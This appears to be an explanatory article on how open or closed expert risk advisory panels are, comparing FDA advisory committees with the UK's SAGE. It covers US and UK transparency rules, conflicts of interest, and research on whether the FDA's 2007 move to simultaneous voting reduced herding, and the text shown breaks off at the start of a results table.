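# Public versus confidential deliberation in expert risk advisory bodies

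## Which parts of an expert panel's work can be open or closed?

An expert advisory body, or panel, is a group of specialists that advises a government or regulator on a risk but does not decide what to do about it. Governments ask panels whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its dangers, how fast a virus will spread, or what harm a new technology could do. Panels may also be called committees, councils, commissions or task forces. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a report for the US Congress, counted 1,021 federal advisory committees in the 2023 financial year. Not all of them deal with risk, but 264 were under the Department of Health and Human Services alone.

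People have long disagreed about how much of an expert panel's work the public should see, and two cases show the extremes. The panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medical products discuss and vote in front of an audience, and each member's vote is identified by name. The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers during a crisis, met in private in early 2020, and at first the government did not even publish the participants' names.

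In both countries the panel advises and somebody else decides. US law leaves the final determination to federal officials, and FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) repeats this for the agency's panels. In the UK, under the *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), scientific advisers should accept that ministers weigh science alongside other considerations. A government can have legitimate reasons to reject sound advice, so a gap between advice and decision does not prove that anyone erred. But outsiders can see the gap only if they can see the advice. Under the *Principles*, the government should therefore explain its decisions publicly, especially when it departs from the advice, and the minister should normally meet the panel's chair before rejecting it.

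### Seven items, and two further choices for each

At least seven parts of an expert panel's work can be open or closed separately, so the labels "public" and "confidential" are too coarse for a whole panel.

1. Membership: who sits on the panel.
2. Members' interests: the shares, research grants, consultancies and other posts that might sway them. Under the UK's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), the panel's secretariat should publish these on the web and keep them up to date, and even paid journalism counts. US practice is more uneven. Members who serve as temporary government employees file financial disclosures with their agency. "Representative" members, who speak for a union or an industry, go through no conflict-of-interest review, because everyone expects them to be partial.
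3. The evidence: the studies, data, models and briefing papers in front of the members.
4. The discussion, or deliberation, in which members weigh that evidence before giving advice. A panel may admit the public to all of it, or hold a closed session, a part of the meeting from which it excludes them.
5. Individual votes, on panels that vote.
6. The minutes, which can be anything from a list of conclusions to something close to a transcript.
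7. The final advice, as the government receives it.

A panel can open some parts of its work and keep others closed. The Government Office for Science's *Improving the transparency of scientific evidence* (2022) defines transparency in terms of evidence, which the public should be able to access, find easily and understand, and which should be released in good time. A panel could fully meet that standard without letting anyone hear its discussions. A single item can also be partly open. For example, a panel can release most of a paper by redacting it, which means removing passages before publication.

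Each item can also be released earlier or later. The General Services Administration, which oversees US advisory committees, reads the law as requiring "contemporaneous access" to deliberation, which lets outsiders object before the advice is settled. US committees have 90 days to certify their minutes and need not publish them before the next meeting, so people who rely on the minutes often learn of the advice too late to change it, though they can still criticize it.

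The other choice is whether the record shows who said what and how each member voted. A panel can publish every argument without saying who made it, or report a nine-to-four vote without names. The FDA has chosen to attribute every vote. Its guidance treats secret ballots as generally unsuitable because the public should be able to connect each opinion with the expert who holds it. Under the UK code, the chair must ensure that the minutes accurately reflect any significant difference of opinion that members cannot reconcile, but the minutes could do this without naming the dissenters.

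Delaying publication and withholding names can partly substitute for each other. A panel that fears lobbying before a decision could publish its members' named positions after the decision is announced. If it fears threats that last for years, delay helps little, and the panel might do better to publish the positions immediately without names.

### The two cases in outline

Supporters of openness argue that people outside the room may know of a study the panel missed, or spot a mistake in its reasoning. They also argue that openness improves accountability. When Congress took up the subject in 1972, Senator Metcalf, who handled the bill in the Senate, warned that special interests could feed information to policymakers at meetings their opponents did not know about and could not have entered. The Senate committee's report raised a similar concern about private influence on officials. Supporters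 also argue that openness helps to build trust and legitimacy. Partly for this reason, *Principles and structures of science advice*, a statement of general principles for advisers, recommends openness of process and deliberation by default, with an exception for security.

Those who favor confidentiality argue that members are more willing to voice doubts, admit ignorance and express unpopular views in private. A specialist may hesitate to say "I don't know" in front of reporters, or to suggest an idea that may soon look foolish. Members may also feel pressure from onlookers, which the FDA's guidance acknowledges in passing when it describes votes taken in full view of "a passionate public". Some material is unsafe or unlawful to release regardless of its effect on members, such as trade secrets, patient records, military secrets and information hazards (true information that creates risk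 if it spreads, such as a method for causing harm).

### The American starting point: a statute

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) covers most committees that a federal agency or the President sets up or controls and that have at least one member from outside the federal government. *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), the section of the U.S. Code that now contains FACA's rules on meetings, makes every meeting open by default. Officials must announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, normally at least 15 days ahead. Anyone may attend or file a statement, subject to reasonable rules. The public may also inspect the committee's records, including working papers and drafts, unless the Freedom of Information Act exempts them. Detailed minutes must list who was present and describe what the committee discussed and concluded, but the statute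 does not require them to record who said what.

The President, or the head of the agency that the panel advises, can close all or part of a meeting. The decision has to be in writing and give reasons, and the committee must then report on its activities at least once a year. The permitted grounds are the ten that the U.S. Code lists for federal commissions under a later law, the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976. Five of them matter most to a panel on risk:

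- properly classified defense or foreign-policy secrets
- matters that another statute requires officials to withhold
- trade secrets and confidential commercial information
- personal privacy
- information whose early release would be likely to frustrate an action the agency proposes to take

The other five deal with internal personnel rules, accusations of crime, law-enforcement records, bank supervision and litigation.

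Candor is not on the list, though agencies did try to close meetings on that ground. FACA originally took its exceptions from the Freedom of Information Act, whose fifth exemption protects internal government memoranda. The Cost of Living Council, a federal body with three advisory committees on food and health, used that exemption to close everything except one portion of one meeting, arguing that members needed to exchange views freely. In *Nader v. Dunlop* (1973), Judge June Green of the federal District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this blanket use. She left open that the exemption could sometimes apply, as even the plaintiffs conceded, but put the burden on the government to justify closing each portion.

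Congress then went further than the judge had. In 1976 it tied FACA to the Sunshine Act's list of grounds for closing meetings. The Administrative Conference of the United States guide *Government in the Sunshine Act* points out that this list has no counterpart to the fifth exemption. The omission reflects the law's purpose of exposing group deliberation as far as possible. In 1989 the same district court held, in *Public Citizen v. National Economic Commission*, that an agency could not close an advisory meeting for the sake of candid discussion under the one ground that still seemed available, that disclosure would frustrate a proposed agency action.

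In practice, committee work is less open than the default suggests. An agency cannot cite candor as a reason to close a meeting, but members can still lawfully hold some discussions in private. They may meet privately to gather information or draft position papers before the open meeting. A subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee also falls outside the Act unless the agency chooses to apply it. Stuessy and Marchsteiner cite a 2020 Government Accountability Office audit that found some committees did not comply with the rules on minutes.

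### The British starting point: codes and guidance

The UK relies on guidance where the US has a statute. The government first issued its code for scientific advisory committees in 2001 and has revised it several times. The 2010 *Principles* and the 2011 revision of the code both followed a dispute over the dismissal of David Nutt, who chaired the government's advisory council on drug misuse (British Ecological Society, *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*; Research Professional News, *Government updates guidance for science advisory committees*, 2011). These documents were therefore concerned as much with advisers' independence as with public access.

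The British *Principles* nevertheless contain a strong presumption that scientific advice to government should be public unless there are overriding reasons, such as national security or the facilitation of a crime. The panel itself controls when its advice is published, though it should talk to the government first. In the United States, by contrast, FACA has the head of the agency receiving the advice decide whether to close a meeting.

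Open Society Justice Initiative's *Request for Information under Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2020), a legal group's demand for SAGE documents, quotes the 2011 version of the code, which was current until shortly after the pandemic began. Committees were to work from "a presumption of openness and transparency". At a minimum, they were to publish their work programs, agendas, minutes, final advice "where appropriate" and an annual report, with substantive papers to follow as soon as possible after the advice had gone out. These requirements cover only documents, so a committee could comply and still hold every meeting in private. When the government consulted on the next version, some of the 15 responses raised open meetings.

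The code is also weaker than a statute. Under its 2021 version, committees are expected to follow it "where possible". If a committee cannot, for example because of security concerns, its secretariat should record why, which is a lighter duty than publishing the reason. The Justice Initiative noted that the government had accepted that the code applied to SAGE, and that SAGE's own 2012 guidance called for its papers to be published in line with the Freedom of Information Act. On paper, then, the British presumption already covered SAGE when the pandemic came. But it included no duty like FACA's to open the meetings themselves, and on 22 May 2020 the Justice Initiative was still writing to ask for documents.

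### The FDA's panels and SAGE on the seven items

The table compares the two bodies. The FDA column describes the normal case under FACA and the agency's voting guidance. For SAGE, one useful record is a personal blog where Lowry copied the government's SAGE page in May 2020.

| Item | FDA panels | SAGE in early 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Public | Secret at first; list of participants online by May |
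| Members' interests | Filed with the agency, which screens for conflicts before the meeting | No register on the page that Lowry copied |
| Evidence | Open to inspection, minus exempt material such as trade secrets | Some papers released afterwards, grouped by meeting |
| Discussion | Open as it happens, apart from any closed session | Closed |
| Individual votes | Public and attributed, shortly after the vote | No formal votes |
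| Minutes | Detailed and open to inspection | Withheld in the first months |
| Final advice | Public at once, through the discussion and votes | Given to ministers in private |

FDA panels and SAGE differ on nearly every row, so if one gave better advice than the other, haste or subject matter could explain it as easily as secrecy. An FDA panel typically takes up a set question on a date announced in advance. SAGE held its fourth meeting on 4 February and its twenty-sixth on 14 April, more than two a week, while the epidemic changed between one meeting and the next. It could not have worked under a 15-day notice rule without the exception US law makes for exceptional circumstances. SAGE's position also shifted during those months. By the time Lowry copied the page, it offered papers from 17 of the first 26 meetings.

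## How does a public FDA panel vote work, and why did the FDA end voting in turn?

An FDA panel usually meets for a whole day and follows the same steps in the same order. Beforehand, the agency's leaders decide whether to convene a panel and what to ask it, and afterward they decide whether to follow its advice. Daval and Kesselheim (2023) point out in *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* that the FDA does not routinely explain these choices. The law requires a panel in a few cases, such as before the FDA issues regulations on compounding, in which pharmacies mix medicines themselves. For most new drugs, the agency decides whether to convene one.

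### A meeting from start to finish

The FDA's staff and the company that makes the product write briefing papers, which members receive two to three weeks before the meeting. The public gets them much later. In 2008 the FDA said it intended to post a version, minus anything exempt from disclosure, at least two full business days before the meeting. That leaves an outside statistician little time to check a trial, but the papers show where the staff stand. Orrick's *FDA Peptide Compounding Vote* (2026), a law firm's preview published two days before a July 2026 meeting on peptides (short chains of amino acids that some clinics sell as treatments), reported that FDA staff opposed all seven substances under review. Members have more time to read the papers, but Sutter (2026), in *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled*, reported one official's complaint that too many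 of them arrive unprepared.

At the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers each present the data and their own analysis, and members question them. Anyone who signed up in advance can also speak for an allotted time during a public hearing, which typically lasts an hour. Twenty-four people spoke at the hearing on the first day of the peptide meeting (Drug Topics, 2026).

Then the panel discusses two to six questions that FDA staff wrote beforehand. The audience stays, but only panel members may talk. A standard drug panel has 11 members, according to Urfalino and Costa (2010) in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA s’ Advisory Committees*. With absences and invited specialists, the number of voters usually falls between 6 and 18. An industry representative takes part but cannot vote.

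On some questions the chair calls a vote, and each member chooses yes, no or abstain on an electronic device. The names and votes go on the record straight afterwards, and members can then explain their votes. On 30 April 2026, for instance, a cancer panel voted 6–3 against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant. McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* reports that the acting chair, Neil Vasan, voted yes. Because the discussion was public, people outside the room could also criticise it. The article quotes a former FDA official who thought the panel had become fixated on overall survival, which the trial was not large enough to measure reliably.

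The FDA can close part of a meeting to protect patients' privacy or trade secrets, such as how a company manufactures a drug. It also removes confidential material from the public briefing papers, so panel members may have read passages that the audience has not.

About a month after the meeting, the FDA posts a full transcript of 300 to 500 pages. The agency makes its own decision separately. Daval and Kesselheim cite research in which the FDA's decisions matched its panels' recommendations in 78% of cases from 2008 to 2015. When the agency rejects a product, it gives no public response to the panel's advice. When it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021, after no panel member had voted in favor, it published a short reply to some of the panel's points, but there was still an outcry.

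### Voting in turn

Until the summer of 2007, FDA panels used sequential voting, in which members vote aloud one after another. Each member stated their name and vote. Many added a comment, and some chairs asked for one. Urfalino and Costa studied the transcripts of 13 drug-panel meetings from January 2005 to July 2007, which covered 38 questions and 737 individual votes.

Urfalino and Costa found that the comments members added to their votes could change what a vote meant. In February 2005 a panel considered whether the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker Merck had withdrawn the year before, should return to the market. Seventeen of the 32 members voted yes. But four of the 17 attached restrictions, such as a lower dose or use only in children, and Urfalino and Costa argue that these four had answered a different question from the one the FDA asked. Without them, only 13 members would have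 voted yes, less than half the panel.

Members also heard each other's votes and sometimes changed their own. At a 2005 meeting on the drug formoterol, one member switched from no to yes on a label warning because colleagues had voiced the same caveat that had led him to vote no. He may have decided that he no longer needed a no vote to express his concern, since it was already on the record. Or he may have been herding, which means voting with earlier voters against one's own assessment.

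Critics suspected herding because the panels agreed so often. Of the 38 votes, 17 were unanimous. An earlier count by Diana Zuckerman, limited to votes on approving or withdrawing a drug, found that 27 of 50 were unanimous. Urfalino and Costa think most of this agreement was genuine, since lopsided majorities were common and evenly split votes were rare. But herding would produce the same pattern, so this does not seem to settle the matter.

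### The conflict-of-interest fight behind the reform

The Vioxx meeting also had a problem with conflicts of interest. The panel narrowly favored both Vioxx and Pfizer's Bextra, another controversial painkiller, and *The New York Times* then commissioned a study of the members' finances. Ten of the 32 had ties to drug companies, most of them to Pfizer. The FDA had rules against such conflicts but could waive them for experts it thought it needed.

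Over the next three years the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended that a substantial majority of panel members be free of significant financial ties to affected companies. Congress capped the share of members who could receive waivers. The FDA proposed to exclude anyone with more than $50,000 at stake, but it could not easily replace everyone who had a conflict. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process* (2007) quotes an FDA-commissioned study, which found that standing members with more expertise were more likely to have needed waivers. The study described the prospect of building alternative panels without conflicts as "speculative".

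The voting reform came out of the same controversy. The FDA did not cite financial conflicts as its reason for changing the voting order, but critics believed that conformity, in which members hold back a differing view because of how others will judge it, favored the drug companies. Urfalino and Costa interpret the reform as protecting a panel's skeptical minority from pressure to go along with the majority.

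Urfalino and Costa date the switch to simultaneous voting to 30 July 2007, so research that puts it in August 2007 differs by only days. The FDA released its draft guidance in the second week of that November, according to FDA Law Blog, and published a formal notice in the Federal Register on 19 November. The final guidance took effect on 5 August 2008. Using that last date to compare votes before and after the reform would wrongly put a year of simultaneous votes in the "before" group.

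Susan Wood, who directed the FDA's Office of Women's Health until 2005, gave a conflicting account in November 2007. She wrote that panels "currently" voted in sequence and that the FDA now proposed to change this. She may not have known that the switch had already happened, or some panels may have switched later than others.

### The rules and the FDA's reasons

The FDA's guidance of August 2008 is a set of recommendations and does not bind the agency. It has five main rules on voting:

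1. Discussion comes first. The chair and the designated federal officer, a government employee assigned to the panel, should draw out the views of all members, including those without a vote.
2. The question should be neutral, with few qualifiers and no double negatives. Officials should clear up any confusion about it before voting starts.
3. Members vote simultaneously, for example by raising hands, holding up cards or marking written ballots.
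4. Nobody discusses or clarifies the question while members are voting.
5. Shortly afterwards, someone reads each member's name and vote aloud for the public record. Members may then explain their votes, and the chair or the officer may allow a second vote on a reworded question.

The FDA's main reason for the third rule was "momentum". It cited two economic models, by Banerjee and by Callander, of how people act when they can see what others have already done. In the simplest case, a member who leans toward no hears three colleagues vote yes, assumes they have noticed something, and votes yes too. The next member then hears four yes votes, although the fourth reflects no new judgment of the evidence. The FDA thought the "passionate public" in the room might increase this risk. It also worried that a remark by a member or an official during the vote could sway members who had not yet voted,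 or could change the meaning of the question, as may have happened with Vioxx.

Wood welcomed the change as good for the panels' transparency and members' independence, and Urfalino and Costa describe the general reaction as favorable. Neither Wood nor FDA Law Blog defended voting in turn, but it had some advantages. Members could attach conditions to a yes, which gives the FDA more information than a bare yes, and they seem to have thought the FDA wanted such comments. Members who voted late could also consider points that earlier voters made but nobody had raised in the discussion. The guidance keeps some of these benefits by moving comments to before and after the vote, and by allowing a second vote if the question turns out to be a bad one.

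The reform should prevent herding in the vote itself, though members can still guess from the discussion how their colleagues will vote. It does much less to reduce pressure from the audience, because a member who is afraid to disappoint a room full of patients knows that everyone will hear his name and vote a few minutes later. These effects don't establish whether the new procedure measurably improved the panels' advice.

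### Why the FDA rejected secret ballots

A secret ballot would prevent herding during the vote and shield members from audience pressure. The FDA dismissed it in one sentence, despite acknowledging its long history in American elections. Urfalino and Costa found no other mention of secret ballots in the agency's documents, and no critic of the FDA who asked for one. They tried to explain why everyone took public voting for granted.

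Part of their answer draws on the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote about voting procedures in 1791. A doctor who hopes a company will hire her for its next clinical trial may be afraid to vote against its drug, but only if the company can find out how she voted, so a secret ballot would free her to vote honestly. If she instead owns shares in the company, she gains from a yes vote whether or not anyone knows about it, and secrecy would only help her hide. A public vote at least lets outsiders compare her vote with her shareholding.

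The FDA and its critics both treated all financial ties as if they were shareholdings. Under its conflict rules, the agency added shares, consulting fees and research contracts into one total. Urfalino and Costa think this was reasonable, since a doctor who depends heavily on a company has probably come to share its interests, but they admit they have no systematic data on this.

They also argue that a secret ballot would often fail to keep votes secret, because a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted. This argument seems weaker, because a unanimous vote exposes no dissenters, and a company would find it hard to punish one member for a vote that everyone cast. A secret ballot would still protect members in a small minority, who need protection most.

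Finally, Urfalino and Costa take the FDA's stated reason for attaching names to opinions to mean that an expert's vote belongs with the reasoning behind it. Panels only partly met this ideal before the reform. In the transcripts from that period, many members gave no reason for their votes, and those who did usually mentioned a single point.

The best argument for named votes is probably the one about shareholdings, but it works only if the public knows members' interests as well as their votes. Waivers for financial conflicts became rare, and fewer than 1% of panel members took part with one between 2012 and 2018, even though Congress had lifted the cap on waivers. But HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026) describes a review of nearly 240 panel meetings from 2013 to 2022. At one in ten drug reviews, a patient or consumer representative was affiliated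 with an organization that the drug's maker supported. The researchers found that members often had not disclosed such ties.

### Fewer votes in 2025, and a partial return in 2026

These rules matter only when the FDA calls a panel and asks it to vote, and it did so less often in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted seven panel meetings that year, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. The count seems to cover only meetings on particular drugs, since the vaccine panel also met in October 2025 to discuss which strains to use. No panel considered a drug application between July 2025 and the end of April 2026.

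Jefferies also found that the FDA went against its panels in three of the seven cases, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024. Seven cases are too few to show much, and the disagreements went in both directions, with two approvals after negative votes and one rejection after a positive vote.

The drop was at least partly deliberate. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said about panels on specific drugs, "I don't think they're needed." He thought they duplicated the agency's own review and made too much work for everyone. He later appeared to soften this view, and resigned in November. Staffing also played a part. An agency insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had kept the FDA from recruiting temporary specialists for a cancer panel in May.

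Meanwhile the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, set up a different kind of meeting, the "expert panel." The FDA lists five for 2025, on talc, infant formula, menopause hormones, antidepressants in pregnancy and testosterone, and a sixth scheduled for February 2026. The list leaves out a July 2025 panel on fluoride, which RAPS's *This Week at FDA* mentions.

These panels do not vote. Daval and Kesselheim say they also differ from advisory committees in that the experts come for a single session, give short individual talks, do not work through questions from the FDA, and are not screened for conflicts beforehand (Craven, 2026, *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*). The menopause panel also had no presentation by FDA scientists, according to Medical Brief. In November 2025 Makary announced the removal of boxed warnings, the FDA's most prominent kind, from menopause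 hormones and said the change was based on that panel. He defended the format by calling traditional committees bureaucratic, long and often conflicted, Inside Health Policy reported in *FDA To Proceed With 'Expert Panels' Amid HRT Conflict Concerns* (2025). But health researchers told the outlet that almost all the menopause panelists stood to gain financially from the decision.

The panels may be unlawful. The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to groups that give advice as a group, and a federal appeals court held in 1993 that it does not cover a collection of individuals giving separate advice. Daval and Kesselheim think the FDA designed its panels to fall outside the Act on this basis, and that a court might well agree. Genevieve Kanter, who studies conflicts of interest at federal agencies, also thinks the panels are probably unlawful but doubts that anyone has enough to gain from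 suing.

The FDA streams these sessions live, so in one sense they are as open as a normal committee meeting. But the FDA chose the speakers and never asked them a set question, so viewers cannot tell how a balanced group would have answered one. Watching a discussion is of limited use without some control over who takes part and what they have to answer.

Votes on drug applications had resumed by the time Makary left in May 2026. On 30 April, the cancer panel voted against camizestrant in the morning and backed another AstraZeneca drug 7–1 in the afternoon. In June, a panel unanimously supported Moderna's flu vaccine (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). At the end of July, a gene-therapy panel voted 9–3 against one treatment and 10–3 for another (BioSpace, *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust*).

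The peptide panel in July took seven more votes, bringing the total to at least 12 products in three months. Its members backed six of the seven peptides (Eglovitch, *FDA advisory committee backs two more peptides, rejects one for compounding list*, 2026), against the advice of FDA staff. Two passed by 8–6 with one abstention. If members had still voted in turn, the last few would have known that the result depended on them. Simultaneous voting does not affect who is chosen for the panel, however. Mintz's *FDA's Advisory Committee Votes on Peptides* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the panel "hastily reassembled", and according to RAPS, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest the week before.

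On 30 September 2026 the FDA announced a nationwide search for new panel members and called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work. This support may not last, since the voting guidance does not say when the FDA should hold a vote and the agency's leadership keeps changing. Kyle Diamantas, who launched the search, was an acting commissioner, and Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported another change on 1 December. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committees for the 21st Century Recommendations Toolkit* proposes that the FDA amend the guidance to call for a vote whenever a panel reviews a medical product. That would make votes harder to avoid once a panel meets, but the FDA could still choose not to convene a panel.

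## Did simultaneous voting make the panels' advice better?

The economic models of herding behind the FDA's reform leave out discussion, but FDA panels talk for most of a day before they vote, so it was unclear how much herding there was to remove. Researchers who have since studied the panels' public transcripts agree that unanimous votes became rarer after the summer of 2007, but disagree about why. The evidence that the advice also became more accurate is weaker than its supporters claim.

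### A worked example of herding

Suppose 11 members must decide whether a drug is safe. Each member's private judgment is right 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and they do not discuss the drug beforehand.

If they vote simultaneously, each member votes according to that judgment. The majority is right whenever at least six members are right, which happens about 92% of the time (the sum of the probabilities of six through 11 correct votes). Unanimity is rare, since all 11 members are right only about 2% of the time (0.7 multiplied by itself 11 times) and all wrong about twice in a million votes.

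Now suppose they vote in turn, and the first two say yes. The third member privately leans no. If she thinks her colleagues are as reliable as she is, she has two judgments in favor and only her own against, so she votes yes. The fourth member can work out that her vote added nothing, but if he leans no he is still weighing two judgments against one, and he votes yes as well. So does everyone after him. A two-vote lead for either side therefore settles the outcome, and the vote can start in three ways:

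1. The first two members are both right (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). Everyone follows, and the panel votes 11–0 for the right answer.
2. The first two are both wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%). Everyone follows, and the panel votes 11–0 for the wrong answer.
3. The first two disagree (42%). Their votes cancel out, and the next two members start again with the same odds.

The panel can go through at most five such pairs. By then the right answer has taken a two-vote lead in 83.4% of cases and the wrong answer in 15.3%. In the other 1.3% the vote is tied 5–5, and the last member decides, with a 70% chance of being right. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time. The vote is unanimous whenever the first two members agree, which happens 58% of the time.

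In this example, the panel loses eight percentage points of accuracy even though every member judges the odds sensibly and none is afraid of their colleagues. When the first two members are wrong, nine others follow them, although on average six of those nine privately had the right answer.

The regulator also learns less from the result when members vote in turn. An 11–0 vote then shows only that the first two members agreed, and it is wrong about one time in six, whereas a simultaneous 11–0 vote is almost never wrong because 11 people reached the same conclusion independently. When members vote in turn, 10–1 is exactly as reliable as 11–0, because it means that the first two members split and the next two agreed. The size of the majority is therefore a poor measure of confidence, since it mostly depends on how long one side took to get two votes ahead.

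The FDA appears to give unanimity extra weight. Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou report in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, that the agency followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of those backed by only a majority. But unanimous cases may also be the easy ones, on which the FDA's staff would have reached the same view anyway.

Members of real panels see the same trial data and presentations, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and unanimity is much more common than 2% even without herding. To detect herding, researchers need to know how the same kind of panel votes when herding is impossible, and the 2007 reform provided that evidence.

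### How many votes were herding?

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) provides the most direct estimate, using 10,466 individual votes on 813 questions about new drugs from 1996 to August 2014. Panels were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn, compared with 29% when they voted simultaneously. The average majority shrank much less, from 87% of the panel to 84%.

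Newham and Midjord then built a statistical model to separate herding from ordinary agreement. In the model, each member has a private impression of the drug before voting and votes yes if that impression meets their own standard of proof. Some members rely only on this impression. Others also consider the earlier votes, and need less convincing to vote yes after a run of yeses. Members can't follow one another in this way when they vote simultaneously, so simultaneous votes help to show how well informed and how cautious members are on their own. The order of yeses and noes in the older, sequential votes then indicates how much members followed one another.

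Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. But only about 9% of sequential votes were herding, meaning that the member would have voted differently if she had ignored the earlier votes. The share is this low because the earlier votes usually agreed with what a member already thought or were too evenly split to change her mind.

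On an 11-member panel, nine percent is about one vote per question, which can turn a 10–1 result into 11–0. When Newham and Midjord simulated panels with this much herding, votes on drugs that seemed equally likely to be good or bad at the outset were unanimous 25% of the time under sequential voting and 9% under simultaneous voting. For drugs that looked promising from the start, the figures were 43% and 29%.

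An estimated 55% of temporary members, whom the FDA brings in for a particular meeting, were potential followers, compared with 38% of regular members. Temporary members are often brought in for knowledge the regular members lack, so herding may have deprived the FDA of some of the knowledge it had sought. Patient representatives were the least likely to follow, though that estimate is imprecise. Education and sex made little difference.

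Newham and Midjord conclude that simultaneous voting makes a panel more likely to reach the right answer, especially when members are poorly informed or naively treat every earlier vote as an independent opinion. But they calculated this from the model and did not check the panels' advice against what later happened to the drugs.

Urfalino and Costa, whose study of the older transcripts extends into the first years of the new system, found a smaller change. In the six drug committees they followed, unanimous votes fell from 45% before the reform to 36% (30 of 83) from then to the end of 2009, a gap that chance could easily produce in samples this small. Majorities of at least 75% that fell short of unanimity rose from 24% to 35%. Panels therefore reached strong agreement, counting both kinds of vote, about as often as before, on roughly 70% of questions. This fits their view that most of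 the agreement was genuine, and suggests that after 2007 one or two holdouts stopped joining the majority at the end.

The transcripts show a few instances of members doing this. At a 2003 meeting on the lung drug Ariflo, one member thought that everyone should be answering no, with caveats, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". In 2001, the last person to vote on the arthritis drug Kineret pointed out that the count was already 5–2 and that his vote could not change the result.

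Most visible changes of mind, however, had a different cause. Urfalino and Costa found 15 switched votes in the older meetings they studied. Ten came in a revote on the painkiller Bextra, after a member complained about the number of abstentions, which fell from eight to two. The other five followed either a remark that an earlier voter had added to his vote or a new round of discussion in the middle of voting. A transcript would not reveal herding on votes alone, because a member who silently changes her mind looks just like one who agreed all along. The reform both ended remarks during the vote and made the votes simultaneous, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show which change mattered more.

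Ending spoken votes probably improved the advice in a way that counts of unanimous votes don't measure. In November 2006 a panel voted on whether the available data showed that the painkiller Celebrex was safe for children with arthritis. One member asked whether he could vote yes for short-term use and no for long-term use. The chair told him to choose, and he voted no. Four others said yes but only for the short term, and their votes were officially counted as yes. The panel voted 8–7 against, with one abstention, and five members with much the same opinion were counted on opposite sides.

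Some members who would once have said "yes, but" may now abstain instead. Abstentions rose from 0.5% of votes to 4.1% in Urfalino and Costa's sample. A finer scale might suit these members better. In 1992 an Institute of Medicine committee considered a proposal for panel members to vote on a scale from one to nine, which would have shown how strongly they held their views, but found the idea "too novel and formalistic" to recommend.

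### Did members also discuss more?

Herding during the vote may be only part of the explanation. Chan and Markou argue that the voting method also changed how members behaved in the discussion earlier in the day. A member who expects to hear her colleagues vote and explain themselves before her own turn can sit back during the discussion. When everyone votes simultaneously, the discussion is her last chance to find out what the statistician or the heart specialist thinks before she votes, so she has more reason to ask.

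One study covered 1,091 votes at 563 meetings on specific drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016. The share of questions with unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after panels adopted simultaneous voting. The estimated fall was smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%, with controls for differences between committees, products, members and questions.

Chan and Markou measured the variety of a discussion with software that maps words so that those with similar meanings sit close together. A meeting that stays on one subject produces a tight cluster of words, and a wide-ranging meeting produces a larger cloud. After the reform, the spread of words along each of the map's 100 dimensions grew by about 3% on average. The change was modest, but there was a visible step between the years before 2007 and the years after. The share of questions that members addressed to one another by name also rose,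 from 8.0% to 9.9%, and quieter members did a larger share of the talking.

Meetings with more varied discussion were less likely to end in a unanimous vote. Chan and Markou estimate that more varied discussion accounted for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity. The remaining fall was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and they conclude that herding on votes is at best an incomplete explanation.

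Their conclusion seems too strong on the last point. An effect that is indistinguishable from zero may still exist, and their best estimate leaves nearly half of the fall to other causes, including herding. Varied discussion may also be a result of disagreement as well as a cause, because members who already disagree will raise more subjects and then split when they vote. The products may also have become harder to judge, although Chan and Markou controlled for several signs of this and found similar results using only the three years on either side of the reform.

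They also counted a vote as non-unanimous if a single member abstained, and abstentions became more common after 2007. This is probably a minor problem, because Newham and Midjord counted only yes and no votes and found a similar drop.

The two studies are hard to combine. Newham and Midjord can explain the extra unanimity with herding alone, but their method uses votes after 2007 to infer how well informed members were before. If the reform also made members better informed, as Chan and Markou believe, that inference is wrong, and the 9% estimate could be too high or too low. Herding and less thorough discussion probably both contributed to the extra unanimity, but nobody has established how much each mattered.

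Other research supports the idea that discussion affects the quality of advice. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) modeled how FDA panels learn from company and agency presenters' answers to their questions. They estimate that cutting the time for questions would usually make the panels' recommendations considerably less accurate. Their data start in 2007, so they cannot compare the two voting methods. They also assume that members have no private information, since everyone hears the same answers. If that were strictly true, members would have little to learn from each other's votes, and the herding in the worked example could not happen.

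### Did the recommendations become more accurate?

Chan and Markou also looked at what happened to the drugs. A panel can err by recommending a bad drug or by rejecting a good one. Rejected drugs rarely reach the market, so the researchers could study only the 215 new drugs that a panel had recommended and the FDA had then approved. They treated three later events as signs of a mistake: the drug left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, the FDA added a boxed warning, or the FDA strengthened an existing one.

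| Event after approval | Reviewed under sequential voting | Reviewed under simultaneous voting | Hazard ratio |
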